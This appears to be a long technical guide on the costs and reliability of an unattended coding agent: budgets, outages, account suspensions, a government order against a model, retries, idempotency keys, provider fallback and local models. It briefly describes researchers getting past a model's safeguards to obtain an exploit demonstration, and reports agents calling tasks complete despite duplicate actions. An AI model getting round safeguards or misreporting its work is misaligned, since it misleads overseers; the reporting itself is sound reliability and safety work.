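Suppose the team's agent has finished step 50 and the tests still fail. It has spent $1.76, and the harness forecasts 30 more steps, which would cost about $1.48 on Opus 5.5 with caching. A working draft would save a developer about ten minutes, which the team values at $10. The agent should continue only if its chance of success is above about 15 percent, where the expected value equals the cost of the remaining steps. At 40 percent, for example, the expected value is $4.00, so the agent should go on. The $1.76 doesn't affect the decision because the team can't get it back.

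If the agent's forecasts are optimistic, this rule lets it continue too often. For example, continuing looks worthwhile if the agent forecasts a 20 percent chance of success and $1.48 in remaining costs. But if the remaining work actually costs twice that, the break-even chance is about 30 percent and the team loses money on average. The harness can correct for this by comparing earlier forecasts with actual bills and checking how often jobs the agent rated at 20 percent succeeded.

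The rule can also be too strict, because it assumes that the agent must commit to all 30 steps. Suppose the overall chance of success is 10 percent, but five more steps, costing 22 cents, would show whether the current idea is right. The idea has a one in five chance of being right, which would raise the chance of success to 50 percent. If it is wrong, the chance of success falls to zero and the agent stops. If it is right, finishing the job would cost another $1.26 for an expected $5.00, a gain of $3.74. One fifth of that gain is about 75 cents, which is more than the 22 cents the check costs, so the check is worthwhile even though committing to all 30 steps at the start is not.

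On a busy night, the agent should also consider what else the money could buy. Spending $1.76 on a new report with a 60 percent chance of yielding a fix worth $10 has an expected return of about $3.41 per dollar. Continuing the first job, with a 40 percent chance of success, returns about $2.70 per dollar. If the $25 nightly limit can't cover both, the agent should start the new report.

Sometimes continuing is worthwhile under the rule but would exceed the cap. Suppose the job has reached step 80 at a cost of $3.24, one test still fails, and the agent has a 60 percent chance of fixing it in 30 more steps for $1.84. The expected value of continuing is $6.00, but the total cost would be $5.08, just over the cap. The agent should ask for more money and include these figures, instead of working until the harness blocks it. At 3 a.m. nobody is likely to answer, so the team could authorize one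 small increase in advance or have the harness set the job aside until morning.

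## How access to a hosted model is interrupted or withdrawn

An agent with money left in its budget can still fail to get an answer to its next call. The causes differ in who acts, how much notice the customer gets and whether access comes back.

| Cause | Who acts | Notice | What the customer loses | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Nobody, on purpose | None | Some or all calls, sometimes sign-in | Usually minutes or hours | None, only waiting |
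| Payment not credited | The provider's billing system | None | All prepaid calls once the balance is zero | Hours | Customer support |
| Account suspension | The provider | None in Belo's case | Every model and all history in the account | About 15 hours for Belo, possibly forever | A form |
| Change of plan or policy | The provider | About a day for OpenClaw users | One way of paying or connecting | Until the policy changes again | Complaint or refund |
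| Government order | A government, through the provider | None for Fable 5 | The named models | 19 days for Fable 5 | Talks between provider and government, or a lawsuit |
| Retirement | The provider | Normally announced ahead | One model | Permanent | None |
| Silent change | The provider | None | The model's earlier behavior | Often unknown | None unless the customer notices |

### Outages

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages and checked those at model developers against status pages and incident reports. For 17 such companies, the registry lists 3,085 incidents between January 1, 2025 and October 12, 2026. Of these, 709 affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day, with an average of about 3.6 hours. Three large providers account for most of them:

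| Provider | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Share of the period, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 5.4% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.7% |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 1.4% |

The share of the period overstates the chance that any one call will fail, because many incidents affect only one product or a fraction of requests. The ranking is also uncertain, because each company decides what to report on its status page. Still, Anthropic had a disruption of this length about every two days, and an agent that runs around the clock is also exposed to those that happen while its owner is asleep.

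Anthropic's outage of September 29, 2026 lasted about an hour for most services. According to the company's status page, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), errors began at 14:00 UTC, but the first notice appeared at 14:21. During those 21 minutes, a harness that checked the page before deciding whether to retry would have found no notice of the outage.

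Anthropic brought the original errors under control at 14:36. By then a second fault was keeping many users from signing in, starting new chats or opening Claude Code sessions, and the company asked signed-in users not to sign out. Most services had recovered by 14:59, although some messages sent during the hour may not have been saved. Anthropic didn't list the API among the services the second fault affected, so an agent using an API key could probably have resumed 23 minutes before one that needed a new Claude Code session.

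Some outages affect only certain models. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* records half an hour of errors in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on October 5, 2026. During such an outage, another model from the same provider may still work.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. All four can produce the same error message, so a customer usually can't tell what went wrong inside the data center.

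Wu also studied trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain to see what stops when AI services fail. These bots earn money partly from price differences between exchanges, and the blockchain records both when someone releases a new bot and when a bot trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new bots fell to about two thirds of the usual level. It was equally low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Bots that were already running traded as usual.

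The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu infers the connection from the timing. But releases of programs unrelated to trading didn't fall, which makes a general network slowdown a less likely explanation. The developers seem to need a model to write their code, but the finished code runs without one. An outage stops the team's agent at once, but an ordinary script could continue any part of its work that is simple enough, such as spotting exact duplicates among bug reports.

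### Payments that don't register

On December 2, 2026, some Anthropic customers who bought usage credits still could not use the service because the billing system was slow to apply their purchases. The models were working throughout. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) reports that the incident began at 03:57 UTC and lasted 1 hour and 14 minutes.

Credit purchases had already been delayed twice that autumn. On September 1, customers whose balance had reached zero bought more credits and still received low-balance errors, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted in IsDown's *Delays in credit purchases* (2026). The problem affected purchases made over more than nine hours. On October 1, another delay lasted six and a quarter hours, according to Pingoru. All three incidents began on the first of the month in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.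 That may be a coincidence, or monthly billing may put extra load on the system.

These delays are awkward for an unattended agent because the error is misleading. The harness receives a message that money has run out, and correctly stops the schedule and alerts the team. Someone adds credits and assumes the problem is fixed, but the agent still can't run. In the September case, the delays affected customers whose balance had reached zero, so buying credits before then would probably have avoided the problem.

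### Suspended accounts

On April 18, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company that offers money transfers and prepaid cards. Mint reports that the notice cited "a high volume of signals" in violation of the Usage Policy but didn't identify any violation. Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and more than 15 hours later Anthropic restored the accounts and apologized. Molina wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive.

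Belo temporarily lost its integrations, saved skills and conversation histories along with the use of a model, because they were all in the same accounts. The company also had access to Google's Gemini, but Molina said switching would mean giving up the history and integrated processes.

Molina implied that the public complaint had helped, adding that "Twitter is a service". A small team whose post nobody shares might wait longer, but one case isn't enough to tell how long an appeal takes without publicity. Anthropic didn't publicly explain what had triggered the suspension.

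An unattended agent may be more likely to trigger a false alarm, because it sends text that nobody on the team has read. If a stranger files a bug report containing attack code, the team's agent passes it to the model, and the provider's filters detect attack code in a request from the team's account. A suspension that covers the whole organization also prevents the team from switching to another model from the same provider.

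Providers claim some of this power in their terms. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to enforce its credential rules without notice. The OpenClaw users who lost subscription coverage that same month could keep using the same models by paying for them separately, but Belo's staff had no such option until the appeal succeeded.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the dispute that followed began with researchers at Amazon who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities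 and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. That evening, the company described it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) as an order to cut off access to Fable 5 and one other model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

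The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

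Customers had no warning of the suspension. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that called either model. The firm was particularly concerned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. An agent set up that way would have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and stopped on Friday evening, while one fixed to Opus 4.8 would have kept running.

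### What the order relied on

Early reports differed about the law behind the order because the letter was still secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) correctly guessed the statute but pointed to a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that it cites:

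- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notify a single company that it needs a license for particular exports, because of a risk that the items will serve military intelligence in certain countries.

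Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

The letter therefore imposed a license requirement, although Anthropic and most news reports described a ban. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's demand for an "individually-validated license" and reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The difference mattered little in practice because, under the regulation BIS publishes, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement had no end date. It would last until another letter revised or rescinded it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

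The order fits the regulation poorly because Section 744.22 concerns a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When someone in Canada sends a prompt to a model in the United States, the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown points to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

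Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access amounts to releasing the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. But the regulations restrict showing source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreigner in the United States and exempt the machine-readable form, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer a release of the model.

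Rozenshtein also raises the theory that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something like a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking certain answers, but the theory is harder to apply to this letter, which named the models and not their answers.

The legal authority for the letter is known, but no court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order overturned (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

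On June 18, four House members asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic's customers would have needed some of the same answers to decide whether to wait or rebuild their agents around another model.

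### The return of the two models

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. After two weeks, a listed company could thus regain access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while a small software team still had access to neither.

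Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter removed the requirement for both models on June 30. According to DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to, among other things, look for security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to some future models and to report significant ways around their safeguards.

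Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown, and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms a little later. A team that had rented Fable 5 through one of those platforms as a backup to Anthropic's service would still have lost access, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

The restored service also included another classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions. If the team's agent were repairing a login page at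 night, a less capable model might write the fix, and nobody would read the notice until morning.

Subscribers also had to keep up with changing limits. Anthropic first included Fable 5 in several plans until July 7, for up to half of the weekly allowance. It then extended the offer to July 12 and planned to charge separately for the model after that. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reports that from July 20 the company instead included it in the Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the allowance, while Pro and Team Standard users had to pay with credits. Willison attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

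### Government action against customers

A government can also bar some users from a model that remains available to others. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products, although other customers could. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court upheld the exclusion. A defense contractor with a Claude agent would have had to replace it, even though Anthropic was willing and able to keep serving the model.

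### Retirement and regional limits

A model's retirement is usually the easiest loss of access to plan for. When a provider marks a model as deprecated, as Anthropic has done with Claude Sonnet 4.5, customers know to switch while it still works. A team can run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and compare the fixes they produce.

Retirement notices go to people, by email or on a documentation page, and don't change the model name in the settings file of an unattended agent's harness. If nobody updates the name, the agent works normally until the retirement date and then fails on every call. Retrying won't help, and no other company can host a closed model without its developer's permission.

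Providers also restrict access by location and ownership. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places where it doesn't offer its services. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Under a rule like that, a team could lose access to its model because its investors changed, even if neither the team nor its agent had moved.

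### Changes under the same name

A model can also change while its name, price and address stay the same. The harness gets no error, so the agent keeps working, perhaps less well. In a related case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covertly weakened answers to some questions about building powerful AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down within about a day. The classifier added in July, by contrast, tells users when another model is answering.

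*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect unannounced changes to a hosted model. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded these log probabilities. They repeated this several times because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed.

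To compare two dates, they averaged the values for each token and measured how far the averages had moved:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i on the earlier and later dates, and n is the number of tokens compared. They then pooled the replies from both dates, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and calculated S for each split. If random splits rarely gave an S as large as the one from the original split by date, the model or the system running it had probably changed.

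The method could detect a single step of additional training in small models that the researchers had altered. Using it to check a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tested.

They also monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while Chutes, which had far more endpoints in the study, averaged 0.8.

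A detected change may be harmless, since new server software or different chips can also shift the probabilities. The method can't show what caused the change or whether the model has become worse at fixing bugs. It also requires the provider to return the probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did. For endpoints that don't, the team could have its agent redo a few old bug reports every week and compare the results, but this costs more and would miss small changes.

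## Keeping work intact and switching to another provider

Suppose the team's agent is 30 steps into a 50-step job when its model stops responding. The agent has rewritten part of an installation script but hasn't run the tests yet. The harness has to wait, stop, or move the job to another model without losing the finished work or repeating an action that can't be undone.

### Which errors are worth retrying

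A failed web request usually returns a numeric status code. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* and OpenAI's *Error codes* describe some errors that waiting may fix and others that need a person:

| What the harness receives | Likely meaning | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| No connection, or a timeout | Network fault, or a request still in progress | Wait and retry |
| 500, 503, 504 or 529 | Fault or overload at the provider | Wait and retry |
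| 429 with a suggested waiting time | Temporary rate limit | Wait at least that long |
| 402, or 429 with a credit or spending code | Money or quota has run out | Stop and message the team |
| 401 or 403 | Revoked key, missing permission or unsupported country | Stop and message the team |
| 400 or 404 | Invalid request, or a model name that no longer works | Stop until someone corrects it |

The HTTP status code alone can be misleading. OpenAI returns 429 both to customers who send requests too quickly and to customers who have run out of credit, so the harness has to read the more specific error code in the reply to tell the two apart. Anthropic can also report an error partway through a reply that began with a success code, so a harness that checks only the status code could treat a partial answer as complete.

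### Waiting without prolonging the outage

Retrying makes one customer's request more likely to succeed but adds to the service's load. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If every client tries three times during a short fault, the load can reach 2,400. At that load, the service can answer fewer than half of the requests even after the fault ends, and it may waste time on some whose senders have already given up. The new failures cause more retries. *Analyzing metastable failures* describes rare outages in which a retry storm like this keeps a system down after the original cause has gone.

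Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make them, so only one layer should retry. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example in which five layers each try three times and can turn one request into 243. Anthropic's client library makes up to three attempts by default. If the team's harness also makes three, and its scheduler starts the failed job three times, a single model call can become 27.

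A reasonable procedure for that layer is:

1. If waiting can't fix the error, stop and message the team.
2. If the provider suggests a waiting time, wait at least that long.
3. Otherwise, wait for a random time between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling starts at one second and doubles after each failure, up to ten minutes.
4. Try again, and return to step 1 if the request fails.

AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the general formula for step 3, where k is the number of retries already made:

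wait = random(0, 1) × min(longest wait, first wait × 2ᵏ)

By default, Amazon's client libraries make three attempts and wait no more than three seconds in total. That is enough for a brief fault, but a model outage can last for hours. With the team's settings, the first ten waits add up to about eight and a half minutes on average, and later waits average five minutes each. The harness would make about 50 attempts during a 3.6-hour outage, compared with about 13,000 if it retried every second.

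The random part keeps clients that failed at the same time from all retrying at the same time. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends a similar offset for scheduled jobs, because so many programs start just after midnight or at the top of the minute. The team could start its nightly run at 12:17 a.m., for example.

### Saving the job

A checkpoint is a saved record that the harness can resume from. For the interrupted job, it should contain the conversation, the state of the files, the money spent and the most recent action with its result. The harness should write down each action before carrying it out and the result afterwards. If the laptop crashes in between, the record will contain an action without a result, which the harness can check when it restarts.

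The cache will probably have expired by the time the model returns. Step 31 then has to write 80,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs 40 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. Without a checkpoint, the team would pay for the first 30 steps again, about 97 cents including output, and the agent might make different choices the second time.

Repeating a model call is mostly a matter of cost, because the model only returns text. Repeating a tool call can do more harm.

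### How an agent pays or sends a message twice

Suppose the agent uses a mail service to email a customer that the bug is fixed, and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, may have sent the email but had its reply lost, or may still be working on it. The harness can't distinguish these cases. If it tries again, the customer may get two emails or, if the request was for a payment, may pay twice.

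Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents make this mistake. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 tasks in a simulated workplace with services such as billing and email, and introduced faults at chosen moments. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. Two weaker models repeated it in 18 percent.

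Checking didn't help when the original request was still in progress. In 56 percent of runs, the strongest models checked, found nothing, tried again and produced a duplicate. Better reasoning can't fully solve this, because until the request finishes, the agent can't tell it apart from a lost request, which it would have to send again to finish the job.

Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known limit. When requests always finished within 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result 99 percent of the time. When the delay could reach two hours, a one-hour wait succeeded only 84 percent of the time.

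An idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request, is a more reliable solution. The service carries out the first request with that label and answers any copies with the original result. When Li made every service accept these keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, so the harness should manage the keys itself.

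*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. This works for a quick retry, but after a long outage the rounded time will have changed, and so will the key. The key would also change if a backup model worded the email differently. It would be safer to build the key from something fixed, such as the bug report's number and the words "notify customer", and to save it in the checkpoint with the exact text of the email. The exact text matters because some services reject a reused key if the content has changed.

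Many services don't accept keys. With those, the agent can check whether an action went through and ask a person if it still isn't sure. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13 percent of the actions they couldn't check and about 30 percent of those they could check but that had no key. They usually asked the simulated operator when they couldn't check, but a check that found nothing gave them false confidence.

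The team should also turn off automatic retries in any tool that makes payments or sends messages. In Li's tests, such retries lowered the share of tasks done exactly once from 72 to 50 percent, because the software repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem. The duplicates are easy to miss, since agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs that contained one.

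### Queues and safe states

During an outage, the harness can queue incoming bug reports on the laptop's disk. tianpan.co's *Disconnected Agent Mode* recommends also queuing the agent's intended actions, each with a stable identifier, so that a background program can carry them out once the connection returns. Before acting on a queued item, the harness should check that it is still needed, since someone may have fixed the bug by hand.

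It also shouldn't work through the whole queue at once. If a sudden increase in a customer's traffic causes an overload error, OpenAI asks the customer to return to the original rate, hold it for at least 15 minutes and then increase it gradually.

Some work can't wait for a model to become available again. If the agent is updating ten servers and the model fails after the third, the servers may be unable to work together. For such tasks, the team has to choose a safe state in advance, a condition in which the system can stay until a person or a model is available. Ordinary software must be able to put the system into that state without calling a model.

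| Interrupted work | Possible safe state |
|---|---|
| Editing code | The edits stay in a separate copy, and nobody's working version changes |
| Updating servers | Every server returns to the last version that passed its tests |
| Watching for errors | A simple alarm with a fixed threshold wakes a person |
| Making payments | No new payments start, and uncertain ones wait for a person |

Stopping is often the safe choice, but not for an agent that watches for errors, because people could take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Returning servers to an older version can fail if the update has changed the format of their data, so the team has to test these procedures as well.

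### What a second provider doesn't inherit

If the outage goes on, the harness could send the job to a model from another company. The files and the saved conversation are on the laptop, but several things don't carry over:

- The cached context stays with the first provider.
- Any conversation history that only the first provider stores is out of reach.
- The first model's reasoning may be encrypted. Claude models from version 5.1 on also tie each piece of reasoning to the exact conversation before it, so a harness that edits the earlier history may get an error until it removes those pieces.
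- Request formats differ. Nous Research's Hermes supports three of them. Even models from one company can differ, as Claude Haiku 5.5 lets developers turn reasoning off and Opus 5.5 rejects the same setting.
- The team may have tuned its instructions to the first model's habits.
- The team knows how often it accepts the first model's fixes, but that record says little about the second model.

Experiments suggest that instructions tuned for one model often still work on another, though performance sometimes drops badly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested such transfers in 49 pairings of models, and accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. On a test of logical inference, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4 percent.

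Some failures are larger than the averages suggest. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models. In *APO-DD* (2026), some tuned prompts that helped one model made another perform worse than it did with the original prompt. All of these tasks are much shorter than an agent's job, where small differences have more time to add up.

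### Changing models in the middle of a job

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheaper model with a stronger one from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model always received the edited files, but the researchers varied how much of the history came with them. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

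| What the new model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files and its own summary of the history | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Cheaper model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The cheaper models benefited from a stronger model's history, but the stronger models did better without a weaker model's history. Moving from Haiku to Opus with the full history was especially poor value, at $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted steps, and solved more tasks.

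In both switches to a stronger model, a summary written by the outgoing model cost less than one written by the incoming model. The outgoing model can't write a summary during an outage, so the harness would need to have saved one earlier.

Ganz and colleagues tested only one company's models, but KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, also tested handoffs between different companies' models. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had a Qwen, Gemma or Devstral model take over. With a full log or written notes, the successor needed 20 to 59 percent fewer steps and 42 to 63 percent fewer input tokens than with the files alone. The full log also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes raised it by less, and for two of the three successors the increase could have been due to chance.

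A useful note lists the changed files, the latest test result and anything still uncertain. The harness can fill in the first two from its own records while the model is down.

Switches between commercial providers are harder to predict. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from several companies, having one model conduct most of a conversation and another give the final answer. On an instruction-following test, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13, compared with the second model handling the whole conversation. On each of their two tests, between 22 and 25 percent of the switches had a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Newer models have replaced most of those nine, so a team planning a switch can't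 look up its own pair of models in the results.

After an outage, the job may also have to switch back to the main model, which could start working more like the backup if the backup is weaker. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models pick up habits from the history they inherit, such as how they word searches and whether they check their work. The paper proposes summarizing only the weaker model's part of the history and keeping the stronger model's part in full. When control alternated between the two models, starting with the stronger one, this raised the share of tasks solved by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points compared with passing on the full history.

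### How much a second provider helps

A service that works 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025 percent

That is about 13 minutes a year. But suppose 0.1 percentage points of each service's downtime come from a cause that stops both. The chance is then roughly:

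0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.001016, or about 0.1 percent

| Arrangement | Time without a model, per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two independent providers | 13 minutes |
| Two providers that share a fifth of their downtime | 8.9 hours |
| Two independent providers, but one switch in ten fails | 4.6 hours |

A small shared cause therefore makes joint downtime about 40 times as long. Two AI companies may rent servers from the same cloud, and a team may reach both through one gateway, such as OpenRouter. Requests to Anthropic's API pass through Cloudflare, a network company, so a Cloudflare fault could also stop a second provider that relies on it. If a large provider fails, its customers may overload the others. A government can restrict several companies in its territory at once, or restrict one model on every cloud, as with Fable 5. The team's own laptop and internet connection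 are also shared points of failure.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when nobody has tested the backup. An expired key or a rejected setting can make the switch fail even when the second provider is working. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the backup model before relying on it. The team could rerun 20 old bug reports every month for about $35 at its usual cost per job, plus a developer's time. Twenty reports would reveal a broken setup or a much weaker model, but two equally good models could easily differ by three solved reports by chance.

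The expense is hard to justify for short outages alone. Suppose the team runs 13 jobs every night, each with a 60 percent chance of producing a fix worth $10. After its $1.76 cost, a job is worth $4.24 on average. Anthropic's disruptions of 1 to 24 hours covered at most 5.4 percent of the period in Wu's registry. At that rate, they would affect about 21 of the team's 390 monthly jobs. Losing all 21 would cost $89, but most would run later.

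But if the team had no usable model for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, it would lose about $1,050 in completed work. The team can therefore wait out most overnight outages and keep the second provider for a suspended account or a withdrawn model. Sending the second provider one in 20 real bug reports year-round would keep the key, billing and settings working, at little extra cost because those reports need handling anyway. The team should also keep some credit with that provider, since a new purchase can take hours to register.

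## Running a fallback model on local hardware

A model on the team's own machine can keep working when a second provider can't help, such as when the office loses its internet connection or a government restricts several companies at once. The team first has to find out whether a useful model fits on the machine and how fast it would run.

### What fits in memory

A model's weights, another name for its parameters, take up memory for as long as the model is running:

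weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, often four, which saves memory but loses some accuracy.

Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each and 13.5 GB at 4 bits each. The 4-bit file is about 17 GB, though, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, presumably because some weights stay at higher precision.

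The context needs memory too. As the model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the token again. In Qwen3.8-27B, 16 of the 64 layers store them for the whole context. Each of those layers has four key-value heads of 256 numbers, and each number normally takes two bytes:

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

At the end of the team's 50-step job, the 118,000-token context takes 7.7 GB of memory. The weights bring the total to about 25 GB, and the software needs some memory as well. AI Engineer's *Local and On-Device AI* describes a very small model with a 288 MB file that used 551 MB of memory while running.

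The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. When Tom's Hardware ran the model on one card, the context could hold only about 32,000 tokens with vLLM and 38,000 with SGLang, two programs for serving models. The team's job starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, so it would run out of room after step 7 or step 9. The choice of software mattered more here than the amount of memory on the card. With llama.cpp, older 24 GB cards held about 112,000 tokens once the testers stored the context at 8 bits instead of 16. That would get the job to step 47, but those cards had no memory left to run the computer's display.

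Mixture-of-experts models contain many small blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* describes a recent one with 125 billion main parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token. The model also has a 51-billion-parameter lookup table and another 4 billion parameters for predicting several tokens at once.

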